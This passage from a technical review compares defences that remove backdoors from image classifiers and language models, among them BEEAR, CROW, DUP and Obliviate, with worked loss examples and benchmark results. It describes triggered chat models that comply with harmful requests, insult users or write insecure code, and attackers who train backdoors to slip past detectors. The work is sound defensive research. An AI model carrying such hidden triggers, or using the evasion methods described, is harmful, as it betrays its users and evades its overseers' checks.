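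In standard ResNets, the numbers in this feature are never negative, so a cosine of −0.8 could not occur. Training can still push z past the old clean feature. Suppose that feature is (0.8, 0.6) and the old triggered feature is (0, 1). If z equals the clean feature, its similarities to the clean and triggered features are 1 and 0.6, and the loss is 0.37. If z moves on to (1, 0), the similarities drop to 0.8 and 0 and the loss drops to 0.18, so training in this example carries z about 37 degrees past the clean feature.

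An experiment with more clean data fits this account. With 20% of the training set, MCLDef had the lowest ASR of the five defences in the comparison, but its clean accuracy fell. Under three of the other defences, clean accuracy rose above that of the undefended model. Yue and colleagues suspected that the repulsion was distorting the clusters of clean pictures. To check, they built MCLDef+, which adds a final round of training with attraction alone:

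L = −sim(z, z_clean)

This loss is lowest when z points in exactly the same direction as the clean feature. Clean accuracy improved. Yue and colleagues recommend MCLDef+ to defenders who have at least 10% of the training data.

### Why repulsion needs a destination

When MCLDef starts, the copy is identical to the old model, so z equals z_trig and their similarity is 1. Turning z slightly in any direction lowers that similarity by the same amount. Repulsion therefore favours no direction, and the first useful push comes from the attraction to z_clean.

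Gradient ascent is the simplest kind of repulsion without a destination. It trains a classifier to increase its error on triggered inputs that carry the attacker's label. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, use the gradient of the loss to explain what can go wrong. If the model gives class k the probability pₖ, one step of size η applied directly to the class scores changes them as follows:

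change in the attacker's class = −η (1 − p_target)

change in any other class k = +η pₖ

Suppose a trigger makes a news classifier label a business story as sport. The classifier assigns probabilities of 0.90 to sport, 0.07 to world news, 0.02 to business and 0.01 to science. A step with η = 1 lowers the score for sport by 0.10 and raises the others by 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01. World news gains the most because it had the second-highest probability, although business is the right answer. After enough steps, the trigger may produce "world news" instead of "sport". Chapagain and colleagues call this trigger shifting. The ASR would not include these errors, because it counts only stories that receive the attacker's original label.

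For this reason they also measure accuracy on triggered inputs and compare it with that of a model retrained from scratch on clean data. In one of their experiments, Llama-2-7B labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and the trigger was an unusual sentence structure that made it label negative reviews positive. After a defence called Negative Preference Optimization, which trains the model to avoid the attacker's output, only 6% of triggered negative reviews were still labelled positive. However, accuracy on all triggered reviews was 66.9%, compared with 79.0% for the retrained model. Since the test set contains about as many positive reviews as negative ones, only about 40% of triggered positive reviews can have been labelled correctly. On average, the trigger now made the model more likely to label a review negative. The size of this effect varied widely between the three training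 runs.

Repulsion alone sometimes works. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports that gradient ascent on true triggered examples removed backdoors well from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. However, the method was unstable, and further training hurt the model. When the defender had to use a recovered trigger, removing the backdoor with gradient ascent often greatly reduced clean accuracy. Defences that push a model's weights, rather than its hidden states, away from their backdoored values raise similar questions.

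A defence can also work without repulsion, as distillation from a clean teacher does. Chapagain and colleagues' own method, TICU, trains a model to give the same prediction and a similar final hidden state with and without the trigger. Its attraction term pulls the result for each triggered input towards the result for the same text without the trigger. TICU was more accurate on triggered inputs than the best rival in 30 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack. However, it still needs an estimate of the trigger, which can be poor. For a syntactic trigger on Mistral 7B and news stories, accuracy on triggered inputs stayed 32 points below that of the retrained model.

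### Three later choices of reference

Three newer defences also push hidden states away, but from other references. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, ICCV 2025) introduces PGBD for image classifiers. *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025; appeared at AAAI 2026) defends language models. *BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces DePLe for medical models that match images with text.

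| Defence | What it moves away from | Where the repulsion acts | What sets the destination | What the defender needs besides the model and clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCLDef | the old feature of the triggered picture | the feature before the classifier | the old clean feature | the target label, to recover a trigger |
| PGBD | the direction of the target class | the last convolutional layer | correct labels on clean pictures | the target label, known or inferred |
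| DUP | the old predictions on suspicious texts | output probabilities | correct labels on clean texts | triggered texts that its detector can find |
| DePLe | the text vectors of a suspect prompt | final text vectors | correct labels on clean images | the suspect prompt |

The defences in the last three rows use a task loss on clean inputs to determine where the hidden states should move. This is weaker guidance than MCLDef's, because the loss doesn't directly specify what the model should do with a triggered input.

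### PGBD penalises a direction

PGBD assumes that a trigger moves a picture's hidden state roughly towards the class the attacker wants. It trains the model to avoid that direction, using only clean pictures.

The defence first computes a prototype for each class, which is a typical hidden state for its clean pictures. For a class c and the target class t, the direction to avoid is

V_c = P_t − P_c

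Amula and colleagues compared these directions with the actual shifts caused by triggers. The two were closely aligned in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, so the defence applies the loss there.

For a clean picture with hidden state f in class c, PGBD takes the squared distance to the picture's own prototype and finds the gradient of that distance. It then adds the cosine between this gradient and V_c to the ordinary classification loss:

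L_p = ‖f − P_c‖²

L = L_classification + λ cos(∇L_p, V_c)

The gradient with respect to f is 2(f − P_c), so it points from the prototype to the picture. Suppose the picture's own prototype is at (0, 0) and the target prototype is at (4, 0). For a picture at (1, 1), the gradient is (2, 2), and its cosine with (4, 0), the direction to the target, is 0.71. For a picture at (−1, 1), the cosine is −0.71 and the loss is lower. Training therefore moves pictures to the side of their class away from the target.

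Because the cosine ignores length, a picture at (0.1, 0.1) gets the same penalty as one at (1, 1), and one at (−100, 100) gets the same penalty as one at (−1, 1). The classification loss must therefore keep pictures within their proper class. The weight λ balances this loss against the penalty. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025), a longer version of the paper, reports that a small λ preserved clean accuracy but left the ASR high, while a large λ lowered the ASR but also reduced clean accuracy, and it settles on λ = 10.

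They also compared PGBD with other defences, including their own runs of MCLDef. Each cell below gives the ASR followed by clean accuracy.

| Data and trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning | MCLDef | PGBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets patch | 88.9% / 92.3% | 8.4% / 92.7% | 0.0% / 89.8% | 0.8% / 90.7% |
| CIFAR-100, Trojan | 100% / 70.0% | 99.4% / 68.9% | 0.0% / 31.5% | 0.0% / 62.5% |
| TinyImageNet, BadNets patch | 94.9% / 57.1% | 89.1% / 58.1% | 0.0% / 30.4% | 18.4% / 48.5% |
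| Celebrity faces, sunglasses | 86.2% / 93.3% | 74.5% / 98.3% | 38.1% / 33.3% | 5.0% / 71.7% |

MCLDef usually removed the backdoor but badly damaged the model on the harder datasets. In the CIFAR-100 test, the model lost more than half of its clean accuracy. The loss was much smaller in Yue and colleagues' own experiments, which used datasets with at most 43 classes and different training settings. PGBD kept far more accuracy but was not always the best choice. On the same CIFAR-100 test, an older defence, I-BAU, reached an attack success rate of 0.9% with a clean accuracy of 66.0%.

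The faces are a harder case because the trigger, a pair of sunglasses, varies from picture to picture. Trigger inversion has no fixed pattern to recover, which puts a defence like MCLDef at a disadvantage. PGBD needs only the direction of the target class, but it still lowered clean accuracy by about 22 points on this small task with ten celebrities.

The longer paper tests this explanation with a variant that replaces V_c with the shift caused by a recovered trigger. When the trigger was a face mask, the variant left the ASR at 57%, compared with 3% for ordinary PGBD. Another variant does not need to know the target label, because it treats each class as the target in turn. Its average ASR stayed below 4% for all eight types of attack. It lost more clean accuracy on the faces, where accuracy fell to 63.3% with the sunglasses trigger, and it needs longer training when there are many classes.

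An attacker who expects such defences can train the model to give triggered images hidden states close to those of clean images. In a test of one such attack, using the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, PGBD cut the attack success rate from 98.1% to 0.3% without lowering clean accuracy. MCLDef cut it to 1.5%, but clean accuracy fell from 88.2% to 74.1%.

### DUP uses hidden states to detect and outputs to repair

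DUP is designed for a defender who has a backdoored text classifier and a small clean dataset but does not know the trigger or the target label. While the model is in use, DUP detects incoming triggered texts by their hidden states, then trains the model to change its predictions on them.

Its detector starts from the observation that layers differ in how well they reveal a trigger. In a backdoored BERT model, Hu and colleagues found that clean and triggered texts were mixed together at layer 1 but formed separate clusters at layer 5. The defender cannot see this without triggered texts, so DUP selects the three layers that best separate clean texts with different labels. At each one, it computes how far a new text's hidden state f lies from the clean average c:

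M = √( (f − c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − c) )

The matrix Σ describes how clean hidden states vary. Suppose the first number in each state typically varies by 1 and the second by 10, independently of each other. A shift of 3 in the first number gives a distance of 3, but the same shift in the second gives only 0.3, because clean texts often differ by that much in that number.

The detector also measures how the hidden state changes from one layer to the next. It splits these changes into perpendicular directions and computes the strongest one's share of the total. If the strengths are 6, 2 and 2, the share is 0.6. A high share means that the changes lie mostly along one direction, which Hu and colleagues take as a likely sign of a trigger. DUP combines the two scores and sets its alarm threshold so that about 5% of clean texts exceed it.

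Across three datasets, four attacks and four models (BERT, BART, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B), the detector missed 6.3% of triggered texts on average and flagged 5.9% of clean ones. It missed far more in some combinations. In BERT, it missed 44% of film reviews with a syntactic trigger and 32% of those in a Biblical style.

The choice of layers strongly affected detection. Hu and colleagues measured detection by AUC, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation. For the BadNets attack on BART, the AUC was 59% with the first half of the layers, 81% with the second half, and 99% with the three selected layers. The selected layers were not always best, since for the syntactic trigger on Llama they gave 93% and the whole second half gave 99%.

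To repair the model, DUP keeps the original as a frozen teacher and trains a copy, the student, through a small set of added weights. The student's loss is

L = −λ₁ KL( student(x′) ‖ teacher(x′) ) + λ₂ CE( student(x), correct label )

where x′ is a flagged text and x is a clean one. CE is the usual classification loss. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the student's probabilities p differ from the teacher's probabilities q:

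KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

The minus sign makes training increase the divergence. The detector uses hidden states, but this loss has no term for them, so the student could meet the goal by changing only its last layers.

The repulsion can also favour a wrong answer. Suppose the teacher gives a triggered business story probabilities of 0.97 for sport, 0.02 for business, and 0.005 each for world news and science. The divergence is log(1/0.02) = 3.9 if the student becomes certain of business, and log(1/0.005) = 5.3 if it becomes certain of world news. The repulsion term is therefore lower for the wrong answer, because the divergence is largest when the student chooses a class to which the teacher gives the lowest probability. The classification loss might prevent this, but it acts only on clean texts.

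On film reviews, DUP reduced the ASR to between 0% and 5.8% for all 16 combinations of model and attack, with clean accuracy between 83.5% and 92.0%. A task with two labels cannot reveal the problem in the news example, because any movement away from the attacker's label leads to the other label, which is the correct one. The ASR also doesn't show whether the trigger now pushes positive reviews towards "negative", as happened in Chapagain and colleagues' Llama-2 test. Checking this would require measuring accuracy on both positive and negative reviews that contain the trigger.

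Hu and colleagues also tested BERT with each part of the loss removed in turn. Without the classification loss on clean texts, the ASR was zero but the model was unusable. When they removed the repulsion term, clean accuracy and the ASR both stayed high. The defence therefore needed both terms here.

False alarms could be a bigger problem in use than in these tests. Suppose 10 of 1,000 incoming texts contain a trigger. At its average error rates, the detector would flag about 9 of them and 58 clean texts. The student would learn to move away from the teacher's predictions on those clean texts, most of which the teacher had labelled correctly.

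Hu and colleagues also tested attackers who train the model to give triggered texts hidden states like those of clean ones. This made DUP somewhat less effective on BERT, but most attacks still failed. The attack success rate after DUP rose from 5.8% to 12.3% for the Biblical style and from 5.5% to 8.4% for the syntactic trigger.

### DePLe moves away from a suspect prompt

The models in DePLe's tests have one encoder for images and another for text. To classify an X-ray, the model compares the image's vector with a text vector for each possible diagnosis and picks the diagnosis whose vector is most similar. Hospitals can adapt such a model by prompt-tuning, which trains vectors that are placed in front of each diagnosis's name. An attacker can supply a prompt trained together with a trigger, so that an image containing the trigger matches the text vector of the diagnosis the attacker chose.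 In this attack, called BAPLe, the trigger is faint noise and a small patch.

DePLe keeps the suspect prompt as a fixed anchor and trains a new one from scratch. If aᵢ is the text vector that the suspect prompt gives for class i, bᵢ is the one from the new prompt, and C is the number of classes, the loss is

L = CE(clean images) − (1/C) Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − bᵢ‖²

These vectors have length 1, so each squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos(aᵢ, bᵢ), which is 0 for vectors in the same direction, 2 for perpendicular vectors and 4 for opposite ones. The repulsion can therefore lower the loss by at most 4, whereas gradient ascent on a classification error can lower it without limit. The defender needs 32 clean labelled images per class but need not know the trigger, the target class or whether the prompt is infected.

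Khan and colleagues tested DePLe on 12 combinations of four models and six datasets of chest X-rays or tissue images. They report the share of triggered images classified as the attacker's class, excluding images that truly belong to it. On average, DePLe cut this share from 96% to 40%. The best result was for MedCLIP on COVID X-rays, where the share fell from 99.6% to 5.1% and clean accuracy rose from 81.3% to 83.3%. For BioMedCLIP on the same X-rays, the share was still 54%.

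DePLe did worst with QuiltNet, a model for tissue images. On two of its three datasets, the attack still worked on 66% of images. Compressing the images as low-quality JPEG files lowered the attack's success rate more than DePLe did, to 45% and 60%. On the first of these datasets, compression lowered clean accuracy from 89.3% to 77.5%, while DePLe raised it to 96.2%.

Khan and colleagues credit the anchor with the gains in clean accuracy because they disappeared when a new prompt was trained without the repulsion term. They suggest that moving away from the old text vectors also separates the classes better. The effect on the backdoor is less clear, because a new prompt trained on clean images might lose much of the attacker's alignment even without an anchor. Measuring how much the repulsion adds would require the same comparison on triggered images.

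The repulsion acts only on the final text vectors. DePLe does not change the image encoder, so the trigger moves an image's hidden states as far as before. The new prompt changes only which class the displaced image resembles most. An attacker who obtained the new prompt could try to train new noise against it, and Khan and colleagues leave such adaptive attacks to future work.

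## Can a defence separate hidden states from attack vectors it does not know?

Most defences that use repulsion start from a clue, such as a suspected target label, a flagged text or a suspicious prompt. A user who downloads a model often has no such clue, and may not know whether the model has a backdoor. Several defences published since 2024 try to work without such a clue. Some weaken the backdoor's influence in general, while others build a substitute for the attacker's vector from the behaviour it would cause.

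### Obliviate enlarges the layers that the user adds

*Obliviate* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2024) is a defence for people who freeze a downloaded encoder and train only a few added parameters. Users can add these in several ways. Adapters are small layers placed between the existing ones. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix. Prefix-tuning puts trainable vectors in front of the input at every layer. In RoBERTa-base, the additions make up 0.4% to 1.4% of all parameters.

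The defence rests on two observations. Added layers normally start with zero or very small weights, which stay far smaller than the frozen ones throughout training and so have little influence on the output. And in a backdoored model, the attention step gives a trigger much more weight in the [CLS] state than it gives to other words. Obliviate adds a loss term for each:

L = L_task + λ₁ L_amp + λ₂ L_reg

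L_amp = − sum of ‖W‖ over all added weight matrices W

L_reg = sum of ‖a‖ over all layers and attention heads

Here a is the list of weights with which one attention head mixes the input tokens into [CLS].

L_amp has a minus sign, so training makes the added weights larger, while the task loss keeps them useful for the user's task. Large added weights can outweigh what the frozen layers contribute, including the backdoor.

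L_reg penalises concentrated attention. The weights in the vector a add up to 1, so its length is smallest when they are equal. With four tokens, the length is 0.5 if each has a weight of 0.25, but about 0.85 if one has 0.85 and the others have 0.05 each. The defender has only clean texts, so training flattens attention in general, and the defence works only if this carries over to triggers. Kim and colleagues also tried deleting the words with the most attention, which lowered the ASR but also removed many harmless words and sharply reduced clean accuracy.

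L_amp has no minimum, because the weights can always grow further. Kim and colleagues therefore stop training after the usual number of rounds. They choose the largest λ₁ and λ₂ that reduce clean accuracy on validation data by no more than 2%.

An attack counts as successful if any of six triggers turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Against the POR attack on a RoBERTa model trained with LoRA on the film-review task SST-2, Obliviate cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 9.04%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.30% to 91.16%. Across three attacks, three tasks and three kinds of added layer, the ASR fell by an average of 83.6 points and clean accuracy by 0.78 points.

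The value of each term depends on the attack. The table gives the ASR for RoBERTa with adapters on SST-2.

| Attack | Attention term only | Enlargement term only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| POR | 12.3% | 5.3% | 5.2% |
| NeuBA | 40.5% | 10.1% | 4.8% |
| BadPre | 5.0% | 13.4% | 2.8% |
| UOR | 22.5% | 13.3% | 6.4% |

Enlargement matters most for the three attacks that target the [CLS] output. For POR, the attention term adds almost nothing.

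The defence was much weaker in some other settings. On the same film reviews, POR still had an ASR of 55.8% against BERT-base with LoRA. The ASR for BERT-large with LoRA was 3.8%, so the combination of BERT and LoRA does not by itself explain the weaker result. Task-specific backdoors with a syntactic trigger still had an ASR of 31% to 43%, probably because they have no inserted word for the attention term to suppress. On a question-answering task, POR triggers lowered the exact-match score of a RoBERTa model with LoRA by 64 points before the defence and 29 points after it.

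Kim and colleagues also tested an attacker who enlarges the encoder's own weights and trains the trigger to draw less attention. The ASR after the defence was still only 5% to 11%. In every case, though, the frozen encoder keeps its backdoor, so anyone who replaces the added layers with new ones trained for another task has to apply the defence again.

### Distance from the attack vector and distance from normal

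Kim and colleagues also compared the output vectors of three RoBERTa models with adapters, all trained on SST-2. One used a clean encoder, one a backdoored encoder, and one a backdoored encoder with Obliviate. They measured how similar each model's output was to an adversarial reference. For POR and NeuBA, the reference was the attack's pre-defined vector. BadPre and UOR have no such vector, so the reference was the backdoored encoder's output.

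The comparison covers all the transformer layers, not only the final [CLS] output. Without the defence, the outputs were very similar to the adversarial reference, especially in the upper layers. With Obliviate, the similarity fell to the level of the clean model, most clearly for POR, NeuBA and UOR. Kim and colleagues conclude that their method eliminates "adversarial traces at all the layers".

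The result is stronger evidence than a low ASR, because changing only the final head could not have produced it. But the measurement does not fully support the conclusion, because the analysis compares the defended and clean models' hidden states with the attack vector but not with each other. If the attack vector is (1, 0, 0), a clean state of (0, 1, 0) and a defended state of (0, −1, 0) both have a cosine similarity of 0 with it, even though they point in opposite directions. In RoBERTa-base's 768 dimensions, two random vectors typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in magnitude, so almost any state counts as far from a given vector.

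POR and NeuBA train only the final output to match the pre-defined vector. At a lower layer, such as layer 3, a trigger could move the hidden state far in an unrelated direction, and its similarity to the pre-defined vector would be low both before and after the defence. Measuring this similarity is therefore most informative in the upper layers, where it was high before the defence.

Kim and colleagues ran the analysis in a setting where the defence had worked, with an attack success rate of about 5% for POR and NeuBA. The BERT-base model with LoRA, where more than half of the attacks still succeeded, would be a harder test. If similarity to the attack vector fell to the clean level there too, similarity would be a poor indicator of whether the backdoor still works.

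### BEEAR finds a displacement by its effect

In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) build a substitute for the unknown shift in hidden states. They study chat models with safety backdoors, which make a model comply with harmful requests or write insecure code when the trigger is present.

They took hidden states from layer 9 of several 32-layer models based on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and plotted them along the two directions in which the states varied most. In each model, the trigger moved the states in roughly the same direction for every prompt. This suggested that a single displacement δ, shared by all prompts, could imitate a trigger, although a two-dimensional plot can't show how much the shifts differ in the remaining dimensions.

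The defender needs harmful requests with suitable refusals, an example of an unwanted reply, and some ordinary conversations. For most of the tests, the unwanted reply was just the word "Sure". Let F(x, δ) be the model's output for prompt x after adding δ to the layer-9 states of the last five tokens. BEEAR alternates between two optimisations. The inner one keeps the model's weights fixed and looks for a harmful displacement:

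δ* = the δ that minimises the average of [ loss(F(x, δ), "Sure") − loss(F(x, δ), refusal) ]

Suppose the untouched model is much more likely to refuse than to comply, with a loss of 6 for "Sure" and 0.1 for the refusal. The value in brackets is then 5.9. If some δ changes the losses to 0.2 and 4, the value falls to −3.8 and the model starts to comply.

The outer optimisation keeps δ* fixed and changes the weights to minimise

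average loss(F(x, δ*), refusal) + average loss(F(ordinary prompt, 0), good answer)

The model learns to refuse despite the displacement, and the ordinary conversations preserve its general usefulness. BEEAR then resets δ to zero and searches again, because the retrained model may be vulnerable in a different direction. The defender can't measure the ASR, so the process stops when a helpfulness score levels off.

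Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight backdoored models. In seven of them, the trigger unlocked harmful answers, and GPT-4 judged the results. The attack success rate fell from 76–83% to 0–7.5% for the five models that the attacker had fine-tuned directly, and from above 91% to 0.8% for the two backdoored through poisoned human feedback. The eighth model wrote insecure code on 8 of 17 triggered tasks before BEEAR and on none after it, though with so few tasks the true rate after BEEAR could still be as high as about 16%.

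Helpfulness rose slightly in all eight models, but it started low. One backdoored model scored 3.62 before the defence and 4.23 after it, compared with 6.37 for the original Llama-2 chat model.

Working on hidden states also meant that the defender did not have to guess where the trigger was in the prompt. Zeng and colleagues compared BEEAR with a search for 12 trigger tokens at the end of the prompt. Both methods worked when the real trigger was at the end. When it was at the start, the attack success rate was still 72% after nearly 21 hours of token search, but 7.5% after about six minutes of BEEAR.

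The defender must instead guess the kind of harm. Zeng and colleagues warn that BEEAR may fail if the attacker's goal, such as inserting particular web links, is quite different from what the defender tries to prevent. For the code model, they avoided having to guess by taking their examples of unwanted behaviour from a held-out part of the attacker's dataset, which a real defender would not have.

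### Reconstructing the shift from the final layer

For image classifiers, a defender can compute a substitute for the unknown attack vector without choosing any harmful behaviour. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) do this using the geometry of the classification head. They reason that a trigger moves an image's final vector far enough to reach the target class, but only a short way, because attackers keep triggers inconspicuous.

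For each class k, their method finds the shortest vector s that would move every clean picture into that class:

minimise ½‖s‖² so that (w_k − w_j) · (xᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every other class j and every picture i

Here xᵢ is picture i's vector just before the head, and w_k is the head's weight vector for class k. Suppose there are two classes, k and j, and w_k − w_j is (3, 4). Two clean pictures with the vectors (−1, −1) and (−2, 1) have dot products of −7 and −2 with (3, 4), so both are on class j's side. To bring both products to at least zero, s must have a dot product of at least 7 with (3, 4). The shortest such vector is (0.84, 1.12), with a length of 1.4.

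Only the picture furthest from the boundary matters for each pair of classes. With 2,500 clean pictures and ten classes, this reduces 22,500 conditions to nine, and a standard solver can find the exact answer.

The defender still has to find the target class. Backdoor training tends to move that class's boundary towards the clean pictures, so its s should be unusually short. Iwahana and colleagues convert the length of each class's s to a z-score, the number of standard deviations from the average over all classes. For the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, the target class scored −2.35 and the next lowest class −0.44. The method identified the right class for all six attacks on each of three datasets.

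However, the threshold depends on the dataset. It was −2.0 for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (a set of traffic signs), but −3.5 for TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. A clean TinyImageNet model had a lowest score of −2.45, so a threshold of −2.0 would have falsely flagged it as backdoored. The method also assumes a single target class.

In the final step, the defender fine-tunes the classifier with the target class's vector, s_p:

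L = CE(head(x), correct label) + β CE(head(x + s_p), correct label)

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the reconstruction reduced the average ASR over six attacks from 99.7% to 2.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.2%. FT-SAM, another form of fine-tuning that does not estimate the shift, did slightly better on both. On the traffic signs, FT-SAM left an average ASR of 34.1% and failed completely against the BadNets patch, while the reconstruction left 2.4%. SAU reduced the average ASR on the traffic signs to 0.1% but had lower clean accuracy.

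### Ignoring a displacement and preventing it

BEEAR and the reconstruction method both add their own displacement to the hidden states and train the model to give the right answer despite it. The real trigger never passes through the model during this training, so neither loss penalises the shift that the trigger causes. In the two-layer toy model of film reviews, the nearest equivalent is the head that ignores the second number. With that head, the attack success rate is zero, but the trigger still shifts the hidden states.

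To stop the trigger from displacing hidden states, a defence would have to change earlier weights. Its loss would have to compare the states for an input with and without the trigger, as Patronus does when it retrains an encoder, so the defender would need the trigger or a good estimate of it. Fine-tuning changes many weights and might reduce the displacement by accident, but a defender can only find out by measuring the displacement the trigger causes before and after fine-tuning.

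Many different triggers could produce the same displacement, so a model that learns to ignore it is protected against all of them. This is why BEEAR could work for triggers at either end of a prompt. But the training protects only against the displacements it includes. In the example with two classes, if fine-tuning leaves a picture 2 units from the boundary, the picture is safe from a shift of 1.4 towards the boundary, but a trigger that shifts it by 2.5 would still succeed.

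### CROW penalises abrupt changes between layers

In *CROW*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) try to stop a displacement from growing as it passes through a language model. They compare each hidden state with the same token's state one layer earlier, so the defender needs neither an attack vector nor a clean model.

Their idea came from a layer profile of Llama-2-7B. They measured the cosine similarity between consecutive layers for clean and triggered inputs, then plotted the difference between the two. They did this for a clean model and a backdoored one, with backdoors that made the model either insult the user or refuse a harmless request. The trigger caused large disruptions in the early and middle layers of the backdoored model, with the largest between the input vectors and the first layer. It made little difference at any layer of the clean model, so the odd trigger word alone does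 not explain the disruption. The profile covers only undefended models, so it suggests why the loss might work but does not measure the loss's effect on the backdoor.

For a text with T tokens and a model with N layers, the consistency loss is

L_cons = average over layers l = 2 … N and tokens t = 1 … T of [ 1 − cos( h_l(t), h_{l−1}(t) ) ]

If a token's state goes from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), the cosine between the two states is 0.8 and the loss for that step is 0.2. If it goes to (0, 1) instead, the cosine is 0 and the loss is 1.

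Clean texts alone may not reveal the unstable directions, so CROW disturbs the input. It computes the gradient G of L_cons with respect to the input vectors and moves every number by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

disturbed input = input + ε sign(G)

With ε = 0.1, an input of (0.50, −0.20) and a gradient of (0.03, −0.70) give (0.60, −0.30). CROW then trains the model to minimise

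L = L_LM + α L_cons(disturbed input)

where L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. This takes 100 clean examples and less than four minutes on one data-centre graphics card.

Min and colleagues argue that the loss limits how much each layer can stretch a small change. If each of 32 layers stretched a change by 20%, it would end up about 340 times as large. At 2% per layer, it would less than double. However, the loss does not guarantee this limit. It keeps a state close to its previous value, but a layer can still react sharply to small differences between inputs. For example, a layer that maps a number h to h + 0.1 sin(100h) never changes it by more than 0.1, yet can stretch a tiny difference elevenfold. Keeping each step small does give a weaker guarantee. If no layer moves a state by more than τ, the distance between the states for two inputs can grow by at most 2τ per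 layer.

CROW reduced the ASR to below 5% in 28 of 32 combinations of model, task and attack. The table shows some of the best and worst results. Every row but one uses the trigger word "BadMagic".

| Model | Backdoor | No defence | Ordinary fine-tuning | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | insults, "BadMagic" | 65.0% | 21.7% | 0.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | refusal, "BadMagic" | 94.5% | 98.5% | 19.6% |
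| Llama-2-13B | refusal, three triggers together | 82.2% | 84.2% | 25.0% |
| Mistral-7B | refusal, "BadMagic" | 92.1% | 92.3% | 2.5% |
| CodeLlama-7B | unwanted code, "BadMagic" | 63.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% |

Raising α slightly brought the 19.6% below 3%. But a defender without the trigger would not know that the first attempt had failed. Min and colleagues also set α to 5.5 for insults and unwanted code and to 11 for refusals, so their choice depended on the attacker's goal. Using a high value everywhere can make a model less helpful. On CodeLlama-7B, raising α from 5.5 to 11 cut the helpfulness score from 3.95 to 3.23. For the insult backdoor in the first row, CROW's model scored 3.80 for helpfulness, above the undefended model's 2.72 but below the 5.35 from ordinary fine-tuning.

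Two variants show which parts of the method matter for the refusal backdoor in Llama-2-7B. Without the disturbed inputs, the ASR was 49%. Min and colleagues also tried aligning only the clean and disturbed input vectors, since the profile showed the largest disruption right after them, but the ASR was still 98%. A defence may therefore need to act in more places than the one where a trigger's effect is most visible.

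*RepGuard*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, also defends language models without knowing the trigger. It looks for suspicious features using their local consistency and how far they deviate between samples, then learns a mask that separates them from the useful part of each hidden state. Against four types of attack meant to cause refusals or harmful compliance, it cut the attack success rate by nearly 80% on average, with little loss on clean tasks.

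### Where later tests found failures

CROW shows a similar pattern on newer models. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) tested it on Gemma-3-4B-IT with six backdoors. The ASR fell from about 100% to 2.5% or less for five of them. The sixth, again a BadNets backdoor that causes refusals, still had an ASR of 24.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning did not weaken that backdoor.

The gap is much larger when the attacker leaves the training labels correct. A dirty-label attack adds the trigger to training examples and changes their labels to the target, while a clean-label attack adds it only to examples that already have the target label. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) tested BEEAR and CROW against both on recent models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. After the defences were applied, dirty-label attacks still had an ASR of about 5% to 20%, compared with 62% to 94% for clean-label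 attacks. On film reviews, some clean-label attacks were as successful after CROW as before it. One possible reason is that a clean-label trigger acts like extra evidence for an answer the text already supports, so it may shift hidden states in much the same way as ordinary words.

BEEAR's dependence on the defender's guess also limited it in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), where it worked steadily on Qwen models but unevenly on Llama models. Against a backdoor that causes excessive refusals, BEEAR left the ASR in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model unchanged on one set of prompts and raised it slightly on another. BEEAR normally trains a model to refuse under a displacement, which is unlikely to counter a trigger that causes refusals, but this can't fully explain the result because it varied with the model. BEEAR also did little against EmbedX, which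 plants its backdoor in the input vectors.

Min and colleagues did not test attackers who train a backdoor to avoid CROW. Evidence from a detector suggests that covering many layers would make such an attack harder. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker who trains Llama-3-8B-Instruct to keep the detector's score low on triggered inputs. When this training was moderately strong, the BadNets attack still succeeded on 27.5% of inputs against a detector that used one layer, while the version that used all layers caught every triggered input. When the training was twice as strong, the attack succeeded on 97% of inputs against the single-layer detector.

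BEEAR repairs models rather than detecting backdoors, but it also works at a single layer. An attacker could train a backdoor that barely changes the hidden states at layer 9, where BEEAR looks for a displacement, and takes effect in later layers. The displacement BEEAR finds might then have little in common with the one the trigger causes.

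## Can a planted backdoor or an estimated direction stand in for the unknown one?

BEEAR searches for a displacement that has the same effect as the unknown trigger. A defender can also create a real trigger by planting a second backdoor in the suspect model. Because the defender chose this trigger, they can easily measure its effect on hidden states and train the model to ignore it. Whether that training also disables the attacker's backdoor depends on how much the two backdoors share inside the model.

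### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

In the Dummy Backdoor study of June 2026, Iwahana and colleagues tested this mainly on chat models with a backdoor that makes them answer harmful requests. The defender first trains the model to comply with 200 harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic" and to refuse 200 without it. The defender then trains it to refuse 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic". The two stages take less than nine minutes in total on one graphics card for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The defender never uses the attacker's trigger but has to know what type of harm the attacker's backdoor causes, because the planted one must cause the same type.

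They planted two backdoors at a time in the same model to find out whether different backdoors have anything in common. At every layer, they computed the trigger-activated change for each backdoor, using the last token of 50 prompts, and took the cosine similarity between the two. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types, such as an inserted word and a writing style. The values varied more in the early layers.

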